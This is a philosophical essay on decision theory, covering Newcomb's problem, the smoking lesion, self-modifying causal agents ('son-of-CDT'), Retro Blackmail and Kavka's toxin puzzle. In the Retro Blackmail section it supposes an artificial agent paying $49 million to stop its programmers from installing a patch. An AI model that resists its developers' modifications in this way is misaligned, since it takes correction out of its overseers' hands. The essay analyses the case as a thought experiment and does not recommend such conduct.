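One participant began with a lesion that gives Susan a liking for cigarettes, a weakness in resisting them and a talent for finding excuses to smoke. Even to someone who knew all about her desires and conscious reasoning, her decision to smoke would still be evidence that she has the lesion, which blocks the tickle defense. The participant then argued that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so anyone who would take one box should also refrain from smoking.

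Another reader objected that choosing to smoke doesn't cause cancer. The reply was that taking both boxes doesn't cause box B to be empty either. A further objection was that Omega studies the agent to find out what she will decide, while no mechanism leads from her decision to her genes. The participant answered that Omega must look at some property of the agent's earlier state, such as a firm belief in one-boxing, and that her decision influences that property no more than it influences a gene.

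This is a good defense of Gibbard and Harper's comparison for someone whose only remaining choice is the act. It doesn't show that she should refrain, since a two-boxer can accept the comparison and conclude that she should smoke.

To show that the analogy fails, a critic introduced Mentok, who takes control of an agent after Omega has filled box B and makes her take both boxes. The million is still there, provided Omega didn't foresee Mentok. But Mentok could also force a person without the lesion to smoke, and she would be no more likely to get cancer, so an intervention this late doesn't distinguish the two cases. If Mentok instead gave a one-boxer a lasting determination to take both boxes a week before Omega examined her, Omega would detect it and leave box B empty, whereas giving a person without the lesion a lasting determination to smoke would still not give her cancer.

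That difference also disappears in a version from the same discussion. An evil Omega examines Susan as an embryo, predicts whether she will smoke, and if so, plants a lesion that will probably give her cancer. The lesion has no other detectable effect, so it serves only as a record of Omega's prediction and a cause of cancer. A change of heart at twenty that Omega didn't foresee would come too late to remove the lesion, but Omega would not have planted it if it had foreseen that something would stop her from smoking. If her parents had made an irrevocable arrangement to stop her from smoking before Omega examined her, and Omega took it into account, they would have prevented the cancer by preventing the smoking.

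The post itself describes a case by the philosopher Andy Egan in which a gene gives a causal decision theorist a different reason to change. The gene causes its carriers to smoke and makes smoking dangerous for them, while other people can smoke safely. Suppose that one person in ten thousand carries it, that half of all smokers are carriers, and that smoking raises a carrier's risk of cancer from 1% to 99%. With the usual stakes, making a randomly chosen person smoke causes her an expected loss of 98 from cancer, less than the 1,000 that smoking is worth. Stopping a randomly chosen *smoker* prevents an expected loss of 490,000.

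A commenter noted that epidemiologists call the second quantity the "effect of treatment on the treated". It measures the effect of an intervention on the kind of people who would have smoked without it. If Susan is confident that she would smoke if left alone, and considers herself typical of those who would, she should use the figure for smokers. A commitment to abstain is then worth 489,000 to her even under CDT. If she ignores the evidence her inclination gives about her genes and uses the figure for the whole population, she will wrongly refuse the commitment. The commenter attributed CDT's apparent failure here to unused information. This seems right, because CDT allows an agent to learn from her inclinations before she considers what her acts would cause.

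| Case | Would an imposed change of procedure alter the payoff? | Would a freely chosen change be evidence about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omega scans the decision procedure | Yes, before the scan | Yes |
| The ordinary smoking lesion | No | Only if the lesion affects who changes |
| Omega reads only a two-boxing gene | No | Only if the gene affects who changes |
| The gene influences which decision theory people adopt | No | Yes |
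| The predictor goes by nationality | No | Not to someone who knows her nationality |
| The predictor goes by past choices | Yes, if it changes the record | Yes, while the record is incomplete |
| Omega plants a lesion in future smokers | Yes, before Omega examines the embryo | Yes |
| Egan's gene makes smoking dangerous | Yes, for carriers | Yes |

The middle column has a yes for some predictors and some genes, and a no for others. Calling something a predictor therefore doesn't settle whether to commit. A causal decision theorist has to find a causal path from her procedure to the payoff, either through something the predictor will examine or, as with Egan's gene, through the act itself. Anyone who can still use such a path can answer Nozick's demand this way, but someone who is already in front of the boxes and asks only which act to perform cannot.

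### MacAskill's objection to a sharp line

MacAskill doubts that a clear boundary exists between predicting a decision and tracking something correlated with it. He is criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which recommends one-boxing when the prediction depends on the same computation as the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares want the theory to permit smoking, so it has to treat the lesion as a mere correlate.

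Suppose a physical process S, such as a lesion, makes people take one box and causes money to appear in box B. MacAskill expects functional decision theory to recommend two-boxing. Now suppose instead that another agent looks at S, sees that it will lead to one-boxing, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects the theory to switch to one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that the influence of S passes through an agent. The case can be varied by supposing that the agent understands only part of what she is doing, or none of it. It can also be varied by making S itself gradually more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch the theory's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

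The best reply to the first example is that the theory shouldn't switch. Vaniver, a forum user, pointed out that S comes before the decision in both versions, whoever looks at it. Rewriting the agent's procedure wouldn't change S, so it wouldn't change the money. The observer has the same role as the Omega who translates a gene into dollars. Her understanding matters only if it leads her to examine something else, such as how the agent reasons.

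Vaniver compared the second example to choosing between hotels. As the price of one hotel gradually rises, a traveler will abruptly switch to the other, and nobody thinks this irrational. Abram Demski, another defender of functional decision theory, noted that CDT's recommendations can change abruptly too. If a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent is in, a slight change in the coin's bias can change what CDT recommends.

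This reply works well for early commitments. Imagine a series of predictors like the Cassandra who scans a few contestants at random and judges the rest by occupation, with each predictor scanning slightly more contestants than the last. A free commitment loses $20 on average if the predictor scans ten of 10,000 contestants and gains $78 if it scans eleven. The best choice changes suddenly between those two predictors, but an agent who misjudges where to switch loses almost nothing.

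The reply is less convincing for functional decision theory itself. The hotel's price rises in small steps, but there might be no degrees to whether two systems perform the same computation. If so, one small change to S could raise the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars, the kind of jump MacAskill finds implausible. Defenders could avoid this with a measure of partial dependence, and Demski sketches how one might work in the case of the Scots. If 10% of them grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose, a Scot who reasons differently might suppose that those 10% would have chosen differently too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction. But Yudkowsky and Soares leave the general account of such dependence as an open problem. In July 2026 the forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* still conceded that the theory may be underdefined,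 and proposed building better-defined variants.

MacAskill anticipates that defenders might accept two-boxing whenever the predictor relies on nationality or something similar. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the intuition in favor of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. This is a fair complaint against anyone who takes one box just because one-boxers are richer, reasoning that would also lead Joe to give up the academic life. The complaint has little force against the case for committing early, which depended on the predictor's method from the start.

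In practice, a person may know a predictor's record without knowing its method. Schmidtz and Wright consider someone who knows only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000. In that position, they would take one box unless they could rule out that their choice influenced the prediction. They treat smoking the same way, since a smoker who isn't sure that a gene explains the correlation has to allow that cigarettes may cause cancer.

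Someone who can commit before the predictor examines her needs less than someone who chooses after the prediction, because she doesn't have to suspect that her act could influence a prediction already made. Even a small chance that the predictor will examine something her commitment would change can be enough to justify committing.

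## What a self-modifying causal agent would become

A commitment to take only box B settles one choice, but an agent who rewrites her whole decision procedure also settles how she will act in later problems, including ones that involve predictors she has never heard of. If she follows CDT and can rewrite herself however she likes, which procedure would CDT recommend she adopt?

### When a theory recommends a different one

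Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so a sufficiently general method should be able to solve it. Skyrms called a method self-recommending for a series of problems if it recommends itself for that series, even if other methods tie with it. Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* (2023) requires only that a theory be one of the options it permits.

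Meacham calls a decision theory self-recommending, relative to an agent's present beliefs and aims, if the strategies it leads its followers to carry out are among those it ranks as best to have. A strategy specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could face.

We shouldn't expect any theory to pass this test for every agent. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better by always betting on heads than by following any theory that relies on her later beliefs, but the fault lies in her memory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same aims, and stick to their theory.

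CDT can fail even for these agents. A week before the examination in Newcomb's problem, CDT ranks a strategy of taking only box B far above a strategy of taking both, but its followers will take both. Meacham gives an example without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its fraction of the apple to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any one piece can't turn a finite number of accepted pieces into an infinite number, so by CDT she should accept each piece as it comes. She gets the whole apple but is expelled, for a total of −9. A strategy of accepting only the first hundred pieces would have been worth almost 1.

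EDT fails too when both boxes are transparent, since its followers would want to bind themselves before looking.

Yudkowsky calls a decision theory reflectively inconsistent if an agent who follows it and can rewrite herself would choose to follow a different one. The related test of self-recommendation concerns how a theory ranks strategies, so it applies even to people who can't change how they decide. CDT fails both tests when the agent expects a Newcomb problem and the examination hasn't happened yet. If the smoking lesion is the only problem she expects, CDT passes both, because it ranks a strategy of smoking 1,000 above a strategy of refraining.

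Sometimes CDT's ranking of strategies doesn't settle. Neal discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent also bets on whether the predictor was right. As she leans toward taking one box, she becomes more confident that the predictor expected her to take one. The best strategy then appears to be taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong. But leaning toward that strategy changes her beliefs again.

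### An agent that will play its own copy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) uses the example of a computer program to show that CDT's advice about self-rewriting depends on when the agent asks for it. The program follows CDT. Someone is about to copy it, and it will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. The players cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff. The program's payoff comes first in each cell.

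| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The program can rewrite itself at time 1 and is copied at time 2. At time 3, the program and its copy each have another chance to rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play.

At time 1, whatever the program writes into its own code will also end up in the copy. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. CDT therefore recommends that it rewrite itself.

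Suppose the program misses this chance and considers the same change at time 3. Let p be its probability that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Rewriting itself no longer affects the other player, so p is the same in both calculations. The change would therefore lower its expected payoff by 1, and it declines. The copy makes the same calculation and also declines, so each of them gets 1.

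The program may have accurate information that its copy is considering the same change and will reach the same decision. In CDT's calculation, that information can affect the value of p but can't make p depend on the program's choice. Soares and Fallenstein object that the two decisions are logically connected, because identical programs with identical inputs can't produce different outputs.

The early change can be worth making even if the copy is imperfect. If the copy does the opposite of the original 10% of the time, rewriting to cooperate at time 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while staying with CDT is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

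It matters that neither program can tell which of them is the original. If the original had a label that the copy lacked, and cared only about its own payoff, CDT would recommend a more exploitative rule at time 1: cooperate if you are the copy and defect if you are the original. The original would then earn 3. Without the label, CDT favors mutual cooperation only because that is the best result the program can still bring about.

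The program has the same preferences at time 1 and time 3, but by time 3 fewer events depend on what it does. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT, this target changes over time, and an agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it.

### The successor and its cut-off

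The same reasoning applies beyond copies. Suppose that at time t an agent can adopt any policy π for her later self, free of charge. CDT ranks the policies by

U(π) = Σ P(o | do(adopt π at t)) · u(o)

where the probabilities are the ones she has at t. She picks the policy whose adoption would have the best effects, and she wants her later self to keep to it even when a fresh causal calculation would favor something else.

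Suppose she expects to play one game against each of two predictors. Both use the standard sums, and each predicts only the choice in its own game. The early predictor examined her before t, and the late predictor will examine her after t. Let p be her probability that the early predictor filled its opaque box.

| Policy adopted at t | Value against the early predictor | Value against the late predictor | Total |
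|---|---|---|---|
| One box against both | 1,000,000p | 990,000 | 1,000,000p + 990,000 |
| Two boxes against both | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000p + 12,000 |
| Two boxes against the early predictor, one against the late | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000p + 991,000 |

Adopting a policy at t has no effect on p, so CDT recommends the third policy whatever p is. Under CDT, making an exception for the early predictor is worth exactly $1,000.

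The procedure that CDT would choose in this way is called son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a short encyclopedia entry, says that the moment when a CDT agent wrote the successor's code has "magical significance" for the successor. The successor takes one box if Omega examines the successor itself, but takes both if Omega examined the original agent and worked out from that what the successor would do. Any agents the successor creates, however much later, will inherit the same cut-off.

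In Yudkowsky's example, an agent rewrites itself at 7 p.m., and Omega, which read its code at 6:59, foresaw the rewrite. In an online discussion, someone objected that the agent had no motive to write an exception that made its successor take both boxes from this Omega, because if the successor always took one box, Omega would have foreseen that too and filled the box. Yudkowsky replied that a CDT agent doesn't reason this way. Nothing it writes at 7:00 can affect what Omega saw at 6:59, so the exception appears to gain it $1,000 at no cost.

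Successors without the exception would do far better on average against this Omega, and the original agent can know that. It still writes the exception because changing its successor's behavior can't affect a prediction based on an earlier examination. A causal decision theorist refuses to be rewritten after Omega has examined her for the same reason.

A reader's comment under Joe Carlsmith's *Can You Control the Past?* (2021) applies this to people. Alice and Bob both follow CDT, and while discussing Newcomb's problem they commit to taking one box from then on, just in case. According to the comment, they would take one box only if Omega based its prediction on their state after the conversation, and would take both if Omega made the prediction earlier, even if it correctly foresaw how the conversation would end.

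### Why the clock is only a rough guide

The successor has to ask whether the rewriting at 7:00 influenced the prediction. The timing of the prediction matters only because causes come before their effects, and a prediction made after 7:00 can still be independent of the rewriting.

| What the predictor does | Did the rewriting influence the prediction? | What the successor takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the new code at 7:05 | Yes | One box |
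| Copies the old code at 6:59, then runs the copy at 9:00 to make the prediction | No | Both boxes |
| Copies the old code at 6:59, but bases the prediction on how the agent behaves at 8:00 | Yes, if the rewriting changed that behavior | One box |
| Makes the prediction on Mars at 7:01, from code transmitted earlier | No | Both boxes |

The rewriting can't affect the predictor on Mars in time, because light takes at least three minutes to get there from Earth. The second and third predictors are harder to tell apart. Both copied the old code, both predict after 7:00, and they may be equally accurate. But the successor leaves the $1,000 behind with the one that was observing something the rewriting had changed, and takes it with the other.

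Son-of-CDT takes account of a correlation only if adopting son-of-CDT helped produce it. Some summaries overstate this by saying that it takes account of any correlation formed after the cut-off and ignores older ones. Suppose a woman who follows CDT adopts son-of-CDT at twenty, and at twenty-one she and a friend come to think alike about whether to vote. If her new way of deciding influenced the friend, then at twenty she had a reason to choose a procedure that would take this into account. If they think alike only because they both read the same book, the correlation is just as recent, but adopting the procedure did nothing to produce it. At twenty she would have seen no benefit in treating her vote as though it settled her friend's, so the procedure she chose won't do so.

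Son-of-CDT also depends on what the agent expects to face. If she expected a rich eccentric to give a large enough reward to people who always choose the alphabetically first option, CDT would recommend that she become one of them.

### Blackmail with the original source code

Soares and Fallenstein argue that doing badly against predictors from its past is a lasting problem for the successor, because it may keep meeting them rather than meeting fewer of them as time goes on. Anyone who keeps a copy of the agent's original code can use it to make new predictions at any time, and none of these predictions will depend on the rewriting.

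They begin with an ordinary blackmail case. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty and for perfectly predicting what programs will do, obtains its source code and builds a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the researcher has released the virus, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay.

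Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this and so releases the virus. Before the researcher obtains the code, however, CDT recommends committing to refuse, because the researcher would then find a program that doesn't pay and leave it alone. CDT likewise recommends committing to one box before the examination in Newcomb's problem.

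In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's *original* source code. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows the agent can do this, and works out what a program with the original code would do. If such a program would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher won't release the virus.

It would clearly be good for the agent to be a program of that kind. But CDT doesn't recommend the protective change, which Soares and Fallenstein call a patch. Let b be the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. If that happens, the agent will lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so on average the patch costs it

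b × $50 million

The patch has no causal benefit to offset this cost, because b depends on what the researcher's model of the agent does. If the model applies the patch, the researcher won't blackmail the agent, whether or not the agent applies it too. If the model doesn't apply it, the researcher will blackmail the agent, and paying will be cheaper than refusing. The agent would decline the patch even if it could apply it before the researcher obtained the original code, because changing its present code doesn't change what the original code was.

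The agent might even pay to avoid the patch. Suppose its programmers are about to install it. The agent knows that the model reasons as it does and that it would itself decline the patch, so it can consistently conclude that the model is certain to decline. Then b is 1, and the agent would lose $50 million more with the patch than without it. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would be willing to pay $49 million to stop the installation. It would then pay the blackmailer $100 million, losing $149 million in total, and consider itself $1 million better off than if it had accepted the patch. A program that would have applied the patch from the start loses nothing.

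That figure applies only if the agent is certain that the model declines. An agent that thought there was only a 10% chance of this would pay at most $5 million, and one that was sure the model would apply the patch would pay nothing.

The argument also depends on the researcher never finding out whether the real agent has the patch. Suppose that installing it would lower the probability of blackmail from b to b − δ, perhaps because the researcher might check the current code before acting. The agent's expected loss is then $150 million × (b − δ) with the patch and $100 million × b without it, so CDT recommends the patch when δ is greater than b/3. If the agent is otherwise certain to be blackmailed, CDT recommends the patch only if the chance that the researcher would notice it and give up is more than one in three. An agent that could publish its new code, or invite the researcher to inspect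 it, should do so.

A further assumption is that the model is a separate instance, which the agent knows it is not. The approach in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* puts this in doubt. If the researcher makes predictions by running the original program in a convincing simulation, the agent considering the patch might be the simulated one. Let s be its probability of this, and suppose that it wants the real agent to keep its money and expects the other instance to decline. If it is the simulation, applying the patch prevents the blackmail and saves $100 million. If it is real, the patch costs $50 million. CDT then recommends the patch when

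s × $100 million > (1 − s) × $50 million

that is, when s is greater than one third. At even odds, the patch is worth $25 million. In Newcomb's problem a probability of about one in a thousand was enough, because the possible gain was so much larger than the possible loss. This gives no help to an agent whose blackmailer predicts its behavior by studying the code without running it.

### Ignoring what it cannot affect

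A causal decision theorist can defend the successor as doing exactly what it should. By definition, son-of-CDT is the procedure whose adoption would do the most good from that moment on. What the agent writes at 7:00 has no effect on whether the early predictor's box is full or whether the researcher's model applies the patch. A successor without the exception would therefore give up $1,000, or risk $50 million, for no benefit that the rewriting could cause.

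Critics answer that son-of-CDT ends up poorer. This is true when comparing agents who had different procedures from the start, since those who would have applied the patch keep their $100 million. Sjölander's policy-maker, choosing a decision theory for a whole population before anyone has examined it, would care about that comparison. But an agent who already follows CDT can't choose to have started out differently, and by following CDT it picks the change with the best effects among those still open to it. To say that another change would have been better, the critics need a different way of working out what would have happened if the agent had made it.

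An agent who reasoned as Soares and Fallenstein recommend would notice that the researcher's model is considering the same patch and will reach the same conclusion. If both apply the patch, the blackmail never happens, and if both decline, it goes ahead. A CDT agent instead compares applying the patch with declining it while holding the model's decision fixed. One of the two outcomes it compares is therefore impossible, because it requires two instances of the same program to decide differently when facing the same choice.

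The two sides disagree about whether the agent should think of itself as one instance or as the program that both instances run. There is a good argument for the causal view. If, after the copying, an outside engineer can reprogram just one of the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and wants that player to do well, the engineer should make it defect, which gains it one point whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein agree. At time 3, a CDT agent likewise treats its own rewriting as a change to one player. Critics reply that the engineer's interference breaks the link between the two programs, so one can defect while the other cooperates. But if the program changes itself as a result of its own reasoning, they say, its copy will make the same change.

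The critics also find the cut-off arbitrary. At midnight the successor may face two equally accurate predictors, one who read its code at 6:59 and one who read it at 7:01, and treat them differently because of a decision it made hours earlier. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that this is sane and concludes that a CDT agent cannot really repair itself. A causal decision theorist can reply that the cut-off marks the limit of what the rewriting could influence. That explains why the original agent wrote the exception, but it is less clear why the successor should still care about the cut-off at midnight, when it can no longer influence either prediction and is already willing to give up $1,000 with the second predictor.

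The agent's successor will take both boxes against every predictor who examined the agent before it rewrote itself, so delay makes the problem worse. Rewriting prevents further losses but doesn't recover earlier ones, so an agent who follows CDT and expects to meet predictors should rewrite itself as soon as it can. For Retro Blackmail, even the agent's first moment is too late, because its original code already exists. While the programmers were writing that code, they could still affect what the researcher would later read, so under CDT their best choice would have been to build an agent that refuses to pay.

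## Does the wish to commit show that two-boxing is a mistake?

Critics often treat a causal decision theorist's wish to change herself as evidence against her theory. Their argument has three steps:

1. Before the predictor's examination, CDT recommends becoming someone who will take only box B.
2. A theory of rational choice that recommends abandoning itself is defective.
3. Therefore CDT is defective, and we should not trust it when it recommends taking both boxes.

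David Gauthier used a similar argument against the view that it is always rational to maximize one's own utility. As Stephen Darwall describes it, Gauthier thought this view was self-defeating because people who follow it will probably do worse by its own standard than people who accept some other theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players would gain from an agreement to cooperate, but often only people whose theory requires them to keep such agreements can make them.

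The first step needs two qualifications. First, CDT recommends the change only to an agent who cares more about outcomes than about how she reaches her decisions. Yudkowsky imagines an agent so proud of thinking clearly that no bribe could make him act as if he controlled what was in the box. This agent doesn't want to change, but only because he values following his theory for its own sake. Few people would value that more than the outcome if box B might contain a cure for their daughter's cancer, as Yudkowsky suggests.

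The other qualification is that CDT doesn't recommend converting to EDT. Son-of-CDT still takes both boxes if the predictor examined the agent before she rewrote herself, so a causal decision theorist who makes the change gives up less than the word "abandoning" suggests. Still, she arranges to do something that will be a mistake by her present theory when she does it. In that sense the first step is true, and most of the dispute is about the second.

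### Paying people to give up their theory

Yudkowsky tests the second step with a case called the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by the rule "take whichever option comes first in the alphabet". It can monitor her thoughts, so taking box A *in order to save the child* doesn't count. A human parent might be unable to comply, because people can't stop themselves from considering consequences. A parent who could rewrite her own code would add an exception so that, if she faces two labeled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on a certain day, she takes the alphabetically first without calculating anything.

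Yudkowsky would think less of any decision theory that did not recommend adding the exception. But the case is not evidence that choosing alphabetically is a good way to make decisions. Someone with enough power can bribe or threaten followers of any theory into giving it up, so the second step is false as it stands.

Gibbard and Harper had made much the same reply about Newcomb's problem. If someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality, they wrote, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed, arguing that there was no million to be had when two-boxers chose, so they did not irrationally turn one down. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money comes first and the irrational act doesn't cause it.

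*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version of the problem from James Joyce, another defender of CDT. On Friday, a psychologist predicts whether a woman will accept a $1,000 bill that he will offer her on Monday. He puts $1,000,000 in her bank account if he expects her to refuse, and nothing if he expects her to accept. Irene refuses the bill and has $1,000,000, while Rachel accepts it and has only the $1,000. Joyce thinks Rachel can admit that she wishes she were more like Irene. She is wishing for Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and can still think Irene picked the worse one.

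Rachel's answer is consistent, but Meacham objects that it shows nothing more, because any act CDT doesn't recommend is naturally irrational by CDT's standard. Evidential decision theorists don't accept that anyone could predictably reward irrationality in advance, and Lewis conceded that they are entitled to deny it.

To show why, Lewis imagined that the predictor announces he will now leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational *under EDT*. With the usual sums, EDT favors one-boxing when the gap, meaning the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing, is more than 0.001.

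| Gap the chooser believes in | Irrational choice under EDT | Gap that the announcement produces |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.001 | One-boxing | About 1, because predicted one-boxers get the million |
| More than 0.001 | Two-boxing | About −1, because predicted two-boxers get the million |
| Exactly 0.001 | Neither | About 0, because nobody gets the million |

Every row contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. Once the chooser knows that an act goes with riches, EDT counts it as rational. Lewis concluded that the dispute about riches is a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its own view of what the money proves. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from riches is inconclusive.

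### When only the decision counts

Yudkowsky thinks the reply about rewarded irrationality works for the Alphabetical Box but not for Newcomb's problem. He calls a problem decision-determined if the only fact about the agent that affects the outcome is what she decides, or will decide, in the choices she actually faces. In Newcomb's problem her decision matters at 7 a.m., when the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and again at 8 a.m., when she takes one box or both. It makes no difference whether she reaches that decision by EDT, habit or alphabetical order. In the Alphabetical Box, by contrast, the superintelligence may spare one parent's child and kill another's even though both parents took box A.

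Under this definition, if a predictor hated the followers of some theory and left box B empty for them whatever they were going to choose, they would have a fair excuse for being poor. Anyone who decides by tossing a coin would have the same excuse under Nozick's rule against randomizing. The gum problem also fails the test, because the gene affects a person's health whatever she decides. A carrier who chews gum and does badly has no reason to wish she had followed a different theory, though she may wish she had different genes.

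A record of past results can't establish that a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week. The few who took vaccine B were ill for a month, but they all happened to have a genotype that reacts badly to B. People with the other genotype would be ill for only a day after taking B, so they should take it if they know this, even though A seems better from the record. Whether a problem is decision-determined depends on how the outcome comes about, so a predictor who goes by occupation doesn't present a decision-determined problem, however good her record.

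Yudkowsky can narrow the second step to the claim that a theory is defective if it recommends that people abandon it in order to do well in a decision-determined problem. The Alphabetical Box is not a counterexample to this claim. CDT fails the test because a causal decision theorist knows in advance that she will do worse than anyone who takes one box, whatever their reason.

A causal decision theorist can answer that this is still the wrong standard of fairness. She does as well as anyone can when the outcome depends only on acts she has performed, and Yudkowsky grants that there is "a scent of justice" in judging her by those alone. On this view, the point of deciding well is to produce good effects through one's acts. A predictor who responds to the decision before the act is rewarding something else, much as if he paid people for believing that the sky is green.

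Yudkowsky borrows a case from Derek Parfit to show that such prizes need not be artificial. A man whose car has broken down in the desert promises a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he knows that once home he will do what is best for himself, which is not to pay. The driver sees this and leaves him there. In Yudkowsky's retelling, the trip costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. The driver only wants to come out ahead and doesn't care whether his passenger is rational.

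This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the predictor must have a grudge against rational people, but it doesn't settle whether the man should pay once he is home. A causal decision theorist can say that it is worth becoming someone who keeps promises, because drivers give such people better options, but that handing over $100 at the end of the trip still achieves nothing (leaving aside his reputation).

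Yudkowsky adds that even a slight dependence on how one is going to decide, say 0.0001, makes CDT's calculations wrong in principle. With the standard payoffs, that dependence would be worth $100, too little to justify giving up $1,000.

Greene explains what divides the two sides by imagining two experiments. In the first, the experimenter assigns *acts* and holds everything else fixed, including the prediction. Two-boxing would then make each subject $1,000 richer. In the second, the experimenter assigns *decision theories* before the predictor examines the subjects, and the theories that lead to one-boxing would make people far richer. Both experiments measure causal effects, and a causal decision theorist can accept both results.

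Greene prefers to judge decision theories by experiments that assign people a theory to follow, and would count a theory as better if being assigned it made people richer. The argument from self-abandonment also relies on what happens when people change theories, but its conclusion is about the act of two-boxing. That conclusion follows only if an act is rational whenever it comes from a theory or disposition that benefits the person who has it.

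### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives reason to doubt this. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m., hours before she is due to drink, and she may then change her mind.

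She doesn't intend to drink the toxin if she plans to change her mind in the morning, so the money is harder to get than it looks. Her son suggests arrangements that would force her to drink it, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, or signing away all her assets to the political party she likes least. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids these, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. By midnight she is gritting her teeth and repeating "I will drink that toxin."

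Kavka draws two lessons from her trouble. The first is that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, not inner commands that people can give themselves at will, and she will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. The second is that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting, though the two usually go together. The million-dollar prize gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

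The scanner plays the role of Newcomb's predictor, and drinking the toxin corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. According to Burgess, both problems show that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. If so, a causal decision theorist's excellent reasons to commit to taking only one box don't imply that she will have any reason to take only one.

In the toxin puzzle, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent can check whether she has the money before she acts, so drinking the toxin would give her no new evidence about it. EDT therefore recommends not drinking, just as CDT does. But an evidential decision theorist facing the billionaire would wish as much as a causal decision theorist that she were someone who would drink. Anyone who thinks this wish discredits CDT in Newcomb's problem should think it discredits EDT in the toxin puzzle.

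Philosophers disagree about why she can't form the intention. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes a popular account on which reasons for intending to do something are always reasons for doing it. The million dollars challenges this account because it is offered for intending to drink the toxin, not for drinking it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* rejects one explanation of this kind but agrees that ordinary agents can't form the intention. It holds that extraordinary agents can, such as Mele's character Ted.

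If ordinary agents can't intend to do what they expect to have no reason to do, then a causal decision theorist who hears about Newcomb's boxes a week early can't simply resolve to take only one, because she foresees that she will have no reason to. She needs a contract, a rewritten decision procedure, or the unusual psychology of Yudkowsky's perfect dieters. The billionaire's offer in Kavka's toxin puzzle rules out outside help, but Newcomb's problem allows it.

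### Keeping to a plan that paid off

Gauthier refused to separate the rationality of an intention from the rationality of acting on it. In a 1986 passage that Greene quotes, Gauthier called a disposition for making choices rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from the aim that one's life go as well as possible. Gauthier thought someone with this aim should adopt whatever way of deliberating would make her life go best, rather than judge each act directly by its effects on how her life goes.

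MacIntosh sets out the argument in steps, two of which matter most here. The first is that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. The second is that acting on an intention is never rational for someone who expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. Gauthier's test therefore compares acting on an intention with never having had it, whereas an orthodox decision theorist would compare acting on it with dropping it now.

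Suppose the day of pain is as bad as losing $10,000. Someone who intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it is $990,000 better off than someone who never formed the intention, so drinking is rational by Gauthier's test. Because drinking is rational, she can form the intention. The same test applies to an agent who committed before the examination to taking one box. She expects far more if she keeps the commitment than if she had never made it, so it is rational for her to leave the $1,000 behind.

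One might object that she would do better still to collect the million and then change her mind. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, reports two replies from Gauthier. First, if she thinks of this beforehand, she may be unable to form the intention to drink. Second, although she might intend to drink and then happen to reconsider, she can't plan this, because someone who plans to reconsider doesn't intend to drink.

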